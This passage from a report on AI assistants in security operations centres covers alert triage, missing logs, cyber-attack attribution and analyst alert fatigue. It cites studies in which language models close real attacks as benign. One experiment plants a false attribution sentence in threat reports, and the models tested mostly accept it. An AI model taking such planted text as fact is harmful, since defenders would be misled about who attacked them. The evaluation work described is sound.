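A second recorded scenario had more varied attacks but only 337 alerts, about 20 of them attacks. AIDA missed one because the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, so the search returned only the original alert. A search for everything the attacker's machine had requested would probably have revealed the scan. The Adversary and Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

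### Closing alerts that show an attack

Complete logs do not guarantee a sound verdict. In Canale's November 2026 simulation, the two Gemini models that filtered out about 90% of false alarms received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and machines involved. Of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, one model still closed 21 (36%) and the other 31 (53%).

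In these cases the models had at least some of the evidence and still judged the activity benign. Their instructions correctly said that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, and gave examples such as engineers using emergency access during an incident. This may have made the models too quick to accept innocent explanations, although Canale did not test this. An explanation an assistant has thought of but not checked is much weaker grounds for calling activity benign than a ticket it has found.

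Six more alerts belonged to attacks, but the model saw no events from the attacks themselves. The published counts imply that Gemini 4, the stronger model, closed all six. Six is a small number, but the 25-event limit leaves a gap in coverage that a report could easily omit.

Overall, Gemini 4 closed 71 alerts as benign, and 27 of them came from attacks. In this attack-heavy simulation, where 57% of alerts came from attacks, a benign verdict reduced the probability of attack to 38%. If the model made errors at the same rates in a queue where 10% of alerts came from attacks, a benign verdict would reduce the probability to about 5%, hardly better than finding nothing with a search that detects half of attacks.

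Without data on people's roles, working hours and devices, the share of attacks still flagged after the smaller model's triage fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. The type of missing log mattered more than the volume. When Canale removed the records of what programs do on production servers, the share of attacks found by one detection method fell from 72% to 28%, before any language model processed the alerts. Removing the traces and performance data, 14% of all records, made no measurable difference. A report that 34 of 35 log sources were available would therefore be of little use unless it named the missing one.

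The simulated company logged every layer of its systems and kept complete identity tables, so a real SOC would probably have more gaps in its data. It also suffered far more attacks than a real company of its size, so the 38% should not be read as a typical error rate.

### Whether newer models handle gaps better

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may handle empty searches differently, but tests of newer models on other kinds of work suggest that the problem persists. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as making a payment, and removed facts that determined whether the action was allowed, such as the approver's spending limit. The information that remained was all true. With full evidence, GPT-6-Luna took a prohibited action in 3% of tasks and Claude-Haiku-5.5 in 5.3%. With critical facts missing, the rates rose to 21% and 33.3%.

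These figures count a task as failed if any of several omissions led to a prohibited action. Averaged over the omissions, GPT-6-Luna's rate was 7.9%. Both models are small and fast, and larger ones may do better. When the agents could request the missing facts from an audit tool, the task failure rates fell to 3.0% and 15.3%, though Claude-Haiku-5.5 did not always use the tool well.

A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety may not be enough. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) withheld one decisive record from three agents in 43 cases of office and technical work. Without it, the agents acted much less often, but they still acted in 46.5–53.5% of episodes. Adding an explicit warning made no clear difference, although a test of this size could have missed a modest effect. AIDA's Strategist received a similar warning and did well, but it also received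 advice on what to search next, so a SOC can't assume that the warning alone would have had the same effect.

### What a report should state about coverage

A benign verdict should list the sources searched, including the machines, accounts and time window. "Checked the logs" is too vague, because it could mean a search for one web address or for everything a machine did. The report should also state whether each source held records for that machine and period. An assistant can test this by searching for something that ought to be there, such as routine activity from the same server. If that search finds nothing, the logs are probably missing.

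The report should list unavailable sources separately, with the reason each was unavailable. AIDA's Executor separates failed searches from those that found nothing, but this works only when the software reports an error. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that tools usually fail silently and that a search tool cannot detect its own failure. When a necessary tool is known to have failed, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, accepts an answer that clearly labels what could not be verified as a result, but not one that works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

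Missing records should affect the probability a report states as well as its text. Suppose the payroll server's process and network records together would expose 90% of attacks, but the process records alone only 30%. If the network records are unavailable, the probability of an attack after an empty search is 7%, and a report that gives 1% is wrong even if it describes the outage carefully. Coverage also affects analytic confidence, which is the strength of the evidence behind a judgment.

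Finally, the report should name the finding that would reverse the verdict, specifically enough that an analyst could look for it. For the tunnel, it might be a connection from an address that no administrator uses, or the named administrator denying that they requested the tunnel. If the finding would appear only in the missing network records, the assistant should recover those records or escalate the alert, because searching the process records further cannot rule it out.

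## Attribution: how likely, and how well supported

If an analyst finds an unexplained connection through the tunnel on the payroll server, managers will want to know who is behind it. An assistant that has read thousands of threat reports can immediately name a known group, but the name may rest on a single address that appeared in one of them.

### Three questions inside "who did it"

The narrowest attribution question is whether two intrusions are related, for instance because both used the same server and the same unusual tool. Analysts call a set of related events an activity cluster. They may then ask which named group is responsible for the cluster and who sponsors that group. People often mix up these levels. MISP Project's *Threat Actor*, a shared catalog, warns that they regularly confuse groups with their first operation or campaign.

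Suppose an intrusion has a 90% chance of belonging to a known cluster. If it does, there is a 70% chance that group G runs the cluster, and if G runs it, a 90% chance that a certain state sponsors G. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%. A claim that depends entirely on an earlier one can't be more probable than it, so the 90% for the cluster does not apply to the state.

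A sponsor can be more probable than any single group if several of the suspected groups work for it. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) studied an attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Technical and intelligence reports point to Ember Bear, Unit 29155 of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Adamov and Carlsson also found indicators that overlap with Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455. An analyst who gave Ember Bear 60% and Sandworm 30% would have to give the GRU at least 90%.

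### Likelihood and analytic confidence

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which is how well supported the judgment is. Confidence depends on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic.

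Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that G is likely responsible" breaks this rule. An acceptable version is "G is likely responsible. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one shared server."

For likelihood, the directive prescribes fixed terms with percentage ranges. The UK government's probability yardstick does the same with slightly different ranges.

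| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

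Both scales are too coarse for triage. If the threshold for review is a 2% probability of attack, an alert at 3% should be reviewed and one at 1.5% should not, yet both fall under "almost no chance" or "remote chance".

The Admiralty system grades individual pieces of evidence. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. The two ratings are separate, so a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source is graded B4, and an unreliable source's claim is graded E1 if other sources confirm it. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades.

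STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence, has one confidence field that runs from 0 to 100. Its documentation maps several scales to that field, and both Admiralty credibility 2 ("probably true") and the probability word "likely" become 70. Someone who receives a 70 therefore can't tell whether the sender meant fairly credible evidence or a fairly probable conclusion. The MISP catalog has a similar problem. Its entry for PLA Unit 61398 lists China as the suspected sponsor with an attribution confidence of 50, which could mean an even chance or evidence of middling quality.

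### Whether one probability already contains both

In a 2019 paper, researchers at the US National Intelligence University questioned the distinction between likelihood and confidence. They pointed out that the same factors determine both, which leaves readers unsure what a confidence level adds. In their examples, which use imaginary countries, an analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. But it would be nonsense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, presumably because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. The researchers also noted that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports, so readers learn little from the label.

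The dispute is old. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. It paired each percentage with a letter showing its confidence in the sources, but later dropped the scheme.

The objection holds when someone has to decide immediately. The rule for reviewing an alert, p > R / M, has no term for confidence. If a system has already lowered a probability because the evidence is weak, lowering it again for low confidence would count the weakness twice.

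But a probability does not show how much new evidence might change it. Suppose two assistants each estimate a 50% chance that group G is responsible. The first has examined all the evidence there is. The second has looked up only one address, and tomorrow's malware analysis will move its estimate to either 90% or 10%. A company that would warn its partners about G only above 80% should wait a day if it is using the second assistant, but has no reason to wait if it is using the first. As with a benign verdict, the confidence statement should name the evidence that could change the estimate. ODNI also asks for this where appropriate.

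The Freedonia example may not apply to alerts. If 999 in 1,000 alerts of some type are harmless, an analyst can call one "almost certainly harmless" without any logs from the machine. The analyst has strong evidence about the type of alert but weak evidence about this particular one, so a single rating of "high" or "low" would hide one of the two.

### How Unit 42 gets from a cluster to a name

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its attribution framework in 2025. Analysts start by forming an activity cluster, which usually requires at least two related events and a written reason for grouping them. In one example, they can form a cluster without knowing who sent a malicious file: one bank receives the file in a phishing email, another finds it on a machine, and a blog post links it to a suspected phishing campaign.

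A cluster's label includes a tag for suspected motive, such as CRI for crime or STA for state sponsorship. Analysts could use a label such as CL-STA-0001 to report suspected state backing before they can name a group.

Unit 42 promotes a cluster to a temporary group when it is confident that a single actor is responsible. This normally takes at least six months of observation. Analysts compare exact commands and tool settings because many intruders use the same general techniques. They also look for contrary evidence, such as a sudden change of targets, and map the activity with the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capabilities and victims.

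Unit 42 names a group only when it has several tracked items for each of those four elements, strong evidence from multiple reliable sources, and high confidence. A review board drawn from several research teams checks the findings before each promotion.

Every piece of evidence starts with default Admiralty grades. The company's own monitoring data gets an A for reliability, which analysts lower if an intruder may have interfered with the logs. An IP address gets a 4 for credibility, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and change hands quickly. Analysts can raise that grade if the address is written into the malware and infected machines are contacting it.

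*From clusters to actors*, Wilhoit and Falcone's presentation of the framework, calls the scoring quantifiable. But Unit 42 says only that an A2 source influences confidence much more than a C3 source, and gives no formula for combining grades. Its analysts also reduce everything to one confidence assessment, which risks blurring ODNI's distinction, although Unit 42 follows the US standard for probability words. Analysts can use the grades to justify a judgment, but the grades are not calibrated probabilities, and confirmed attributions are too scarce to check them easily.

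Attribution can take years. Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015, linked the 2015 activity to the group Stately Taurus in 2023, and completed the link between the group and the malware in 2025. An assistant that names a group seconds after an alert has skipped most of these steps.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan also describe attribution as a process in their 2015 article *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. They distinguish a tactical layer (how the intrusion worked), an operational layer (what the attacker was doing overall) and a strategic layer (who is responsible, and why). They treat attribution as a matter of degree and say the result depends on the analysts' skill, the time available and the political stakes. A triage assistant works mostly with tactical evidence, such as files, addresses and log entries, so it needs other evidence to support a claim about who sponsored the attack.

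### When three matches are one piece of evidence

Suppose group G is one of ten equally likely suspects, and investigators find an indicator that is four times as common in G's intrusions as in the others'. The odds that G is responsible rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Three independent indicators of this strength would multiply the original odds by 64 and raise the probability to 88%. If all three come from the same fact, such as one shared server, the probability is still 31%.

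Most cases fall in between. To weigh a second indicator, an analyst should ask how often it appears in intrusions that show the first. If it appears in 95% of such intrusions by G and 80% of those by the others, it raises the probability of G only from 31% to about 35%.

Copying makes duplicate evidence common. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public repositories of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognizing malware, and found that 89% of the content was duplicated. Matches on rules from five repositories may therefore all reflect one analyst's judgment. That judgment may also be old, since the median delay between a rule's creation and its appearance in a mirror repository was 4.2 years.

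### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

An intruder can also plant several indicators at once. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts found similarities with the malware of several groups. Cisco Talos, a security research team, noted that two groups may take code from the same source, and that some groups copy a rival's features to mislead investigators. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) concluded that the overlaps provided many leads but did not support a conclusive attribution, and that the mixture might be a false flag.

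Kaspersky, a security company, then found what looked like much stronger evidence. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools that built them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the one in earlier malware from Bluenoroff, part of the North Korean group Lazarus. SecurityWeek reported that no other files in Kaspersky's database had this header.

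A hypothetical calculation shows why even a unique match is not conclusive. Suppose the initial probability that Lazarus is responsible is 10%, its malware always has this header, and one in 10,000 unrelated files has it by chance. The match would then raise the probability to 99.9%. But if there is also a 1% chance that another intruder would forge the header, the probability is only about 92%. The chance of forgery limits how much the match can raise the probability, however rare the header is.

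Kaspersky's researchers rechecked the header after an investigation at an affected site in South Korea, where the motives and methods did not fit Lazarus. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the header did not match the program's code, so someone had copied it from Lazarus malware. The header was therefore no longer evidence for Lazarus, but the discovery did not identify anyone else.

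Kaspersky was therefore much more confident about the header than about who was responsible. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* quotes Kaspersky's team as having "100% confidence" in the header finding. Kaspersky said the question of responsibility was still open, but noted that some of the methods had appeared in earlier operations by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28.

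In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, or Sandworm, over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. If the charges are correct, the clues pointing to Sofacy, the GRU's Unit 26165, led to the right sponsor but the wrong unit.

AI may make it easier to imitate another group's attacks. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, had AI agents imitate five state-backed groups on simulated networks. In the runs where the agents got furthest, 55–80% of the techniques they used appeared in the imitated group's public profile. The researchers, most of whom work for a security vendor, conclude that agents like these fundamentally undermine attribution by technique.

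That goes further than the evidence. The study did not measure whether analysts would name the wrong group, and a 71% match with one group's profile means little if other groups' profiles match nearly as well. In the early stages, all five imitations used the same techniques. Still, if imitation became easier, any match that an intruder can fake would be weaker evidence. In the Lazarus calculation, raising the chance of forgery from 1% to 5% lowers the probability from 92% to 69%.

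### An intruder who is not on the list

An assistant that chooses from a list of known groups can't be right if the intruder isn't on the list. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero compared two public catalogs in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025). ATT&CK, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, listed 152 groups and the techniques they use. Malpedia, a malware catalog, listed 800 groups, of which 655 were not in ATT&CK.

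Suppose an assistant divides 100% of the probability among the listed groups and gives group G 80%. If there is a 40% chance that the intruder is not on the list, G's real probability is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The list therefore needs an entry for "another or unknown group" with its own probability. The assistant can't calculate that probability from the catalog sizes, because some groups are far more active than others.

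Even a listed group may be hard to recognize. Saha and colleagues found that only 52 of the 152 ATT&CK groups (34%) had a technique that no other listed group used. The most common technique, getting a victim to open a malicious file, was linked to 79 groups. Even after they combined both catalogs and added software, exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from threat reports, 64% of groups had no unique behavior. A behavior that looks unique may also be linked to another group in a later report.

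Some benchmarks do not allow for an unknown actor. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) has models choose the most plausible actor from a set of candidates, although it usefully tests campaigns, reused infrastructure and false flags separately. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes CTIBench, which typically scores answers against fixed labels. Under exact matching, a model that answers "unknown" when the evidence is poor scores no better than one that guesses wrong.

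### What language models do with threat reports

In most tests, models read reports that already attribute the attack, which is easier than working out the attribution from evidence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, on campaigns by 86 groups.

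GPT-4o identified the responsible group 87% of the time, but got both the group and the campaign's start date right only 72% of the time. A claim about both can't be right more often than a claim about the group alone. When given a group's name and description, the models identified its country correctly in 70–78% of cases.

The researchers also calculated GPT-4o's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

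| Question | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group in a report | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Group and start date | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Group's country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Type of group, such as criminal or state | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Examples and fine-tuning made calibration worse in every row. A SOC that calibrated the model on group names would also have learned little about its confidence when naming countries or types of group.

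To test consistency, Mezzi and colleagues asked each question ten times with randomness set to the minimum. Average scores varied by at most 2 percentage points for reading reports and 6 points for recalling facts about groups. Those figures may understate the inconsistency, because a model can change its answer on many reports and still get the same number right.

A successor study, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, October 2026), used the same collection of reports to test two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with GPT-6.1-Sol as a stronger comparison. On the test set, the two smaller models found at least 96% of the responsible groups, but only 28–34% of the group names they returned were correct. Qian counted every name a model returned, so these figures are not comparable with those of Mezzi and colleagues.

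The models rarely invented entries. Across groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques, Qian estimates that about 66% of the false entries were things the source report mentioned only as background, and about 1% had no support in the text. This estimate relies on labels from other language models. The university assistant also treated background as a finding when it named malware from an alert's documentation.

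Stated confidence was of little use, averaging 80–90% or more while accuracy ranged from 5% to 32% across the kinds of entry. GPT-6.1-Sol was also badly miscalibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.63. Agreement among five repeated answers was better calibrated and more useful for ranking. The 30% of group names with the most agreement were right 18–23 percentage points more often than average. But 11 of the 13 highest-ranked names were wrong, so a team should not accept the top names without reviewing them.

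Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, attributing the attack to another organization. DeepSeek accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%. This is partly due to the design, because a model can't determine from the report alone that the sentence is false. However, the added sentence made the report contradict itself, which should have lowered the model's confidence. In the related tests with false vulnerabilities, models assigned about as much confidence to the false entries as to the true ones.

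Tests in which a model works from the evidence are rarer. Adamov and Carlsson gave ChatGPT the indicators and techniques from the WhisperGate attack. The case for Ember Bear was strongest when they fine-tuned the model or gave it additional intelligence. They concluded that suitably tuned AI can solve the attribution problem, but one attack whose attribution they had already established is too little evidence for that conclusion.

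### Attack or equipment fault

Sometimes the question is only whether there was an attack. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms in simulated water networks. An alarm could come from a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, unusual but legitimate operation, or a faulty sensor. The decision model, Jev, received six hours of readings with consistency checks and chose one of these four causes or "insufficient evidence".

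Jev's raw answers favored physical faults, so the researchers divided each cause's probability by its average over 40 unlabeled cases. For example, if Jev gave 35% to an attack and 45% to a fault, dividing by their averages of 30.2% and 42.9% would give scores of 1.16 and 1.05, changing the verdict from a fault to an attack. This correction raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each cause, from 0.41 to 0.57. However, the adjusted scores are not probabilities of attack in a real control room, because all four causes were equally common in the tests.

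The "insufficient evidence" option had almost no effect. The four averages add up to 99.8%, so Jev gave this option well under 1% on average, and the final rule considered only the four causes. Adding "unknown" to a list of suspects may likewise achieve little unless someone checks that the model uses it when it should.

Jev recognized only 34% of the attacks, compared with 60–71% of the cases with other causes. The attacks were hard to spot because the intruder falsified readings to conceal them. A classifier trained on 200 labeled cases recognized 87%. But its F1 score fell from about 0.91 to 0.24 when the researchers withheld each type of event from its training in turn. Jev's score stayed at about 0.63 because it used no labeled examples.

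Mu and colleagues then let Jev close a case as harmless (legitimate operation or a faulty sensor) only if a set of hand-written rules gave the same verdict. All other cases went to a language model for review. This cut the number of reviews by about a third without lowering the average F1 score.

The result for attacks was worse. In a test with 200 cases of unfamiliar types, Jev and the rules agreed to close 76, of which 21 (28%) were attacks. Attacks made up 25% of the whole test, so this agreement was no evidence that a case was not an attack. The average score did not fall, partly because the reviewing model also missed most of these attacks, but the number of attacks given any verdict other than harmless fell from 20 of 50 to 15.

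## Alert fatigue and what it does to judgment

When a system hands a doubtful case to a person, the outcome depends on how carefully the person examines it. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and care that follows from handling many alerts, most of them false. People often use the term for three other effects, each with its own cause and remedy.

| Effect | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
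| Alert fatigue | Handling many alerts, most of them false | Fewer needless alerts |
| Vigilance decline | Long, unbroken monitoring during a shift | A break |
| Prevalence effect | Attacks make up a tiny share of what the analyst sees | A higher share of attacks |
| Discounting | The source of the alert has usually been wrong | A better source, or strong evidence in the alert |

Suppose a detection rule is wrong 99 times in 100, and missing an attack is as bad as doing 50 extra reviews. An alert is then worth reviewing only if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A routine alert from this rule has a 1% probability, so closing it is the right decision, even if it turns out to be an attack. An analyst who merely discounts the rule would still react if the alert were for a password stealer on a payroll server, but a fatigued analyst might not read far enough to notice.

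From outside, it can be hard to tell whether analysts discounted an alert or were too tired to act on it. During the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, a malware detector raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the security team may have been skeptical of the alarm, which would be discounting. Tired analysts or a poor handover could have produced the same result.

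### What analysts report

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of the queue. The researchers consider most of those alarms benign positives, not the result of faulty rules. Survey participants' figures varied widely. One found one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, which matches the 99%, but another found 50 in 200.

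Interviewees described two opposite reactions to vague alarms. One analyst said that unclear descriptions leave people unsure whether an attack happened, so they do nothing. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks said its analysts passed on too many alarms because they were afraid of missing something. An assistant that writes "possibly malicious" could trigger either reaction.

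Management can also encourage haste. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which doesn't distinguish careful closures from careless ones. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, which has been the most common SOC metric for ten years.

These are self-reports from a small, mostly British sample recruited through senior contacts, and they can't show whether analysts missed more attacks as false alarms increased. Poor explanations don't prove fatigue either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the correct decision 83% of the time but could rarely justify it correctly. A manager reading their tickets might think they were careless when they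 had recognized the alarm from experience.

### Experiments on false alarms and rare attacks

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested volunteers at a university, some from security courses. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. In one group 25 of the alarms (50%) were false, and in the other 43 (86%) were. The analysis covered 51 people, who did not know how reliable the detector was and received no feedback on their decisions.

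The experiment found no significant difference in the share of attacks participants caught. The medians were 83% with fewer false alarms and 86% with more, but the averages were 78% and 69%. The set with more false alarms had only seven attacks, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline.

Precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, fell from a median of 80% to 33%. Most of that fall would occur even if judgment stayed the same, because fewer of the alarms were real. Suppose someone always escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. With 25 of each, they escalate 20 attacks and 5 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. With 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, they escalate about 5.6 attacks and 8.6 false alarms, and precision falls to 39%. Both groups classified about three-quarters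 of their alarms correctly.

The clearer effect was that participants who saw more false alarms worked more slowly, averaging 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6 in the other group. They reported no greater workload or frustration. Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about a full shift, let alone months of them. Participants made decisions faster as the session went on, which could reflect either learning or fatigue.

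The extra time also suggests that these participants were checking the alarms more rather than discounting them. Discounting is easier to see when people know how reliable an alarm is. Layman and Roden describe earlier experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people complied with about that share of alarms.

Trusting a poor source less is reasonable, but examining its alarms only as often as they prove correct can be a bad policy. If a quarter of alarms are attacks and an analyst can't tell in advance which ones, an analyst using a 2% threshold should examine every alarm. Examining only a quarter of them would miss about three-quarters of the attacks.

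In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied how the rarity of attacks affects people's ability to catch them in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate (three emails). Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

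The two experiments are compatible. If 86% of the alerts in a queue are false alarms, 14% are attacks, which is well above the rate at which Sawyer and Hancock saw the clearest harm. Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer only when real attacks are very rare. Attacks are probably that rare in many SOC queues, although an alert differs from an ordinary email because a rule has already flagged it as suspicious.

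### What the alert-volume surveys measure

In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who encountered them "very frequently", which the survey defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. Lemon also writes that alert fatigue affects 35% of respondents in their cloud work, but the answer they had selected was "high volume of security alerts", which may cause fatigue but is not a measure of it. Rapid7, a security vendor, sponsored the survey.

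Vendors have also published counts of alerts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports how many alerts went uninvestigated in Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) reports that Vectra AI based its *2026 State of Threat Detection and Response Report* on 1,450 people. Antipov's Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026) gives the Vectra report's alert figures.

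| Vendor | What it sells | Alerts a day | Left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | AI triage | Median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% |
| Crogl | AI for security operations | 4,330 on average | 63% |
| Vectra AI | Threat detection | Almost 3,000 on average | 63% |

All three companies benefit if buyers believe that people cannot keep up with alerts. They may have reported their figures honestly, but the figures don't describe a typical SOC. Prophet Security's mean is ten times its median because a few very large organizations raise it, and the other two averages may have the same problem.

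Respondents may also count different things. Alahmadi and colleagues' advisers used "alerts" for the output of individual tools and "alarms" for the smaller number that remain after software combines related alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 million network alerts at one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day, which is more than any team reads one by one.

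"Investigated" can also mean very different amounts of work. The average organization in Crogl's survey had seven people and investigated 37% of its 4,330 daily alerts, or about 229 per person. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves about two minutes per alert. In Prophet Security's survey, a thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes and a mean of about 75.

In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. Expert Insights' headline makes the more alarming claim that "many" ignored alerts become incidents. The 60% figure does not show how dangerous the average ignored alert is, because it would include a respondent who ignored 10,000 alerts and had only one become a serious incident.

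In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) cites the SANS 2025 SOC survey for the claim that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. In its summary of the paper, SANS cites the same survey for the claim that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure appears in the text of the survey report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025). TandemTrace sponsored the paper, and Fuchs uses the company's AI platform as an illustration.

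### The work an uncertain verdict creates

A cautious assistant can add to the workload, because someone has to review each alert it marks "possibly malicious". The table gives the daily reviewer hours for a SOC that receives 3,000 alerts, using Fuchs's assumption of 10 minutes per alert and Prophet Security's median and mean.

| Marked uncertain | Alerts to review | 10 minutes each | 45 minutes each | 75 minutes each |
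|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 25 hours | 113 hours | 188 hours |
| 10% | 300 | 50 hours | 225 hours | 375 hours |
| 20% | 600 | 100 hours | 450 hours | 750 hours |

The mean review time is a better guide to total workload than the median, because a few long investigations take up much of the time. If analysts spend 80% of an eight-hour shift on alerts, each has 6.4 hours a day for review. Reviewing the 300 alerts in the middle row would take eight analysts at 10 minutes per alert, or 59 at 75 minutes. A team of seven could handle about 270 uncertain alerts a day at the faster pace (9% of the total) but only 36 at the slower one (1.2%).

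The actual investigation time could be lower if the assistant has already gathered the evidence. Prophet Security reports that 72% of teams using AI cut their investigation time by at least a quarter, which would reduce 375 hours to 281 or less. The time could also be higher, because the uncertain alerts are probably harder than average and the table leaves out the alerts that the assistant marks malicious.

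Even 600 reviews are fewer than 3,000. But the workload may rise at a SOC that used to leave most alerts unread, because a manager will find it harder to defend ignoring an alert marked "possibly malicious" than one nobody had opened.

Giving each alert a probability instead of a single "uncertain" label can reduce this work. Suppose 300 alerts a day are marked uncertain, of which 30 have a 10% probability of attack and 270 have a 0.3% probability. If missing an attack is as bad as doing 50 reviews, the threshold for review is 2%, so analysts should review the 30 and close the rest. At 10 minutes each, the reviews take 5 hours instead of 50. The closed alerts will contain about 0.8 attacks a day, compared with 3 among those reviewed. Those misses are as bad as about 40 reviews, but closing the alerts saves 270.

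This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If an assistant gave all 300 alerts their average probability, about 1.3%, a SOC with the same threshold would close every one. If it inflated its estimates to avoid blame, it would send every alert to analysts, much like the staff who passed on every alarm to be safe.

### Would fewer alerts cure fatigue?

The usual remedy is to show analysts fewer alerts, with the most likely attacks first. Analysts would have more time for each alert, and a larger share of those they opened would be real, so they would have less reason to distrust the queue. Layman and Roden's results offer some support, since participants with fewer false alarms worked faster without catching significantly fewer attacks.

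Sawyer and Hancock raise an objection they call the prevalence paradox. As automation removes attacks, the remaining attacks become rarer, and people get worse at noticing them. A better filter could therefore make the people who back it up less reliable.

Whether this happens in triage depends on which alerts the automation removes. Suppose 30 of 3,000 alerts are attacks, a rate of 1%. If an assistant correctly closes 2,500 harmless alerts, analysts see 30 attacks among 500 alerts, a rate of 6%. If it instead handles the 27 most obvious attacks and closes 1,500 harmless alerts, analysts see three attacks among 1,473 alerts, a rate of 0.2%. Both designs shorten the queue, but the second cuts the attack rate to a fifth of what it was and leaves analysts the least obvious attacks.

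A SOC should track the share of attacks among the alerts its analysts open. A high share doesn't prove that the filter is safe, because it leaves out attacks whose alerts the filter wrongly closed. An expert quoted in Crowley's 2026 survey warns that a model trained on known threats will be most confident in the cases where it is most deceived.

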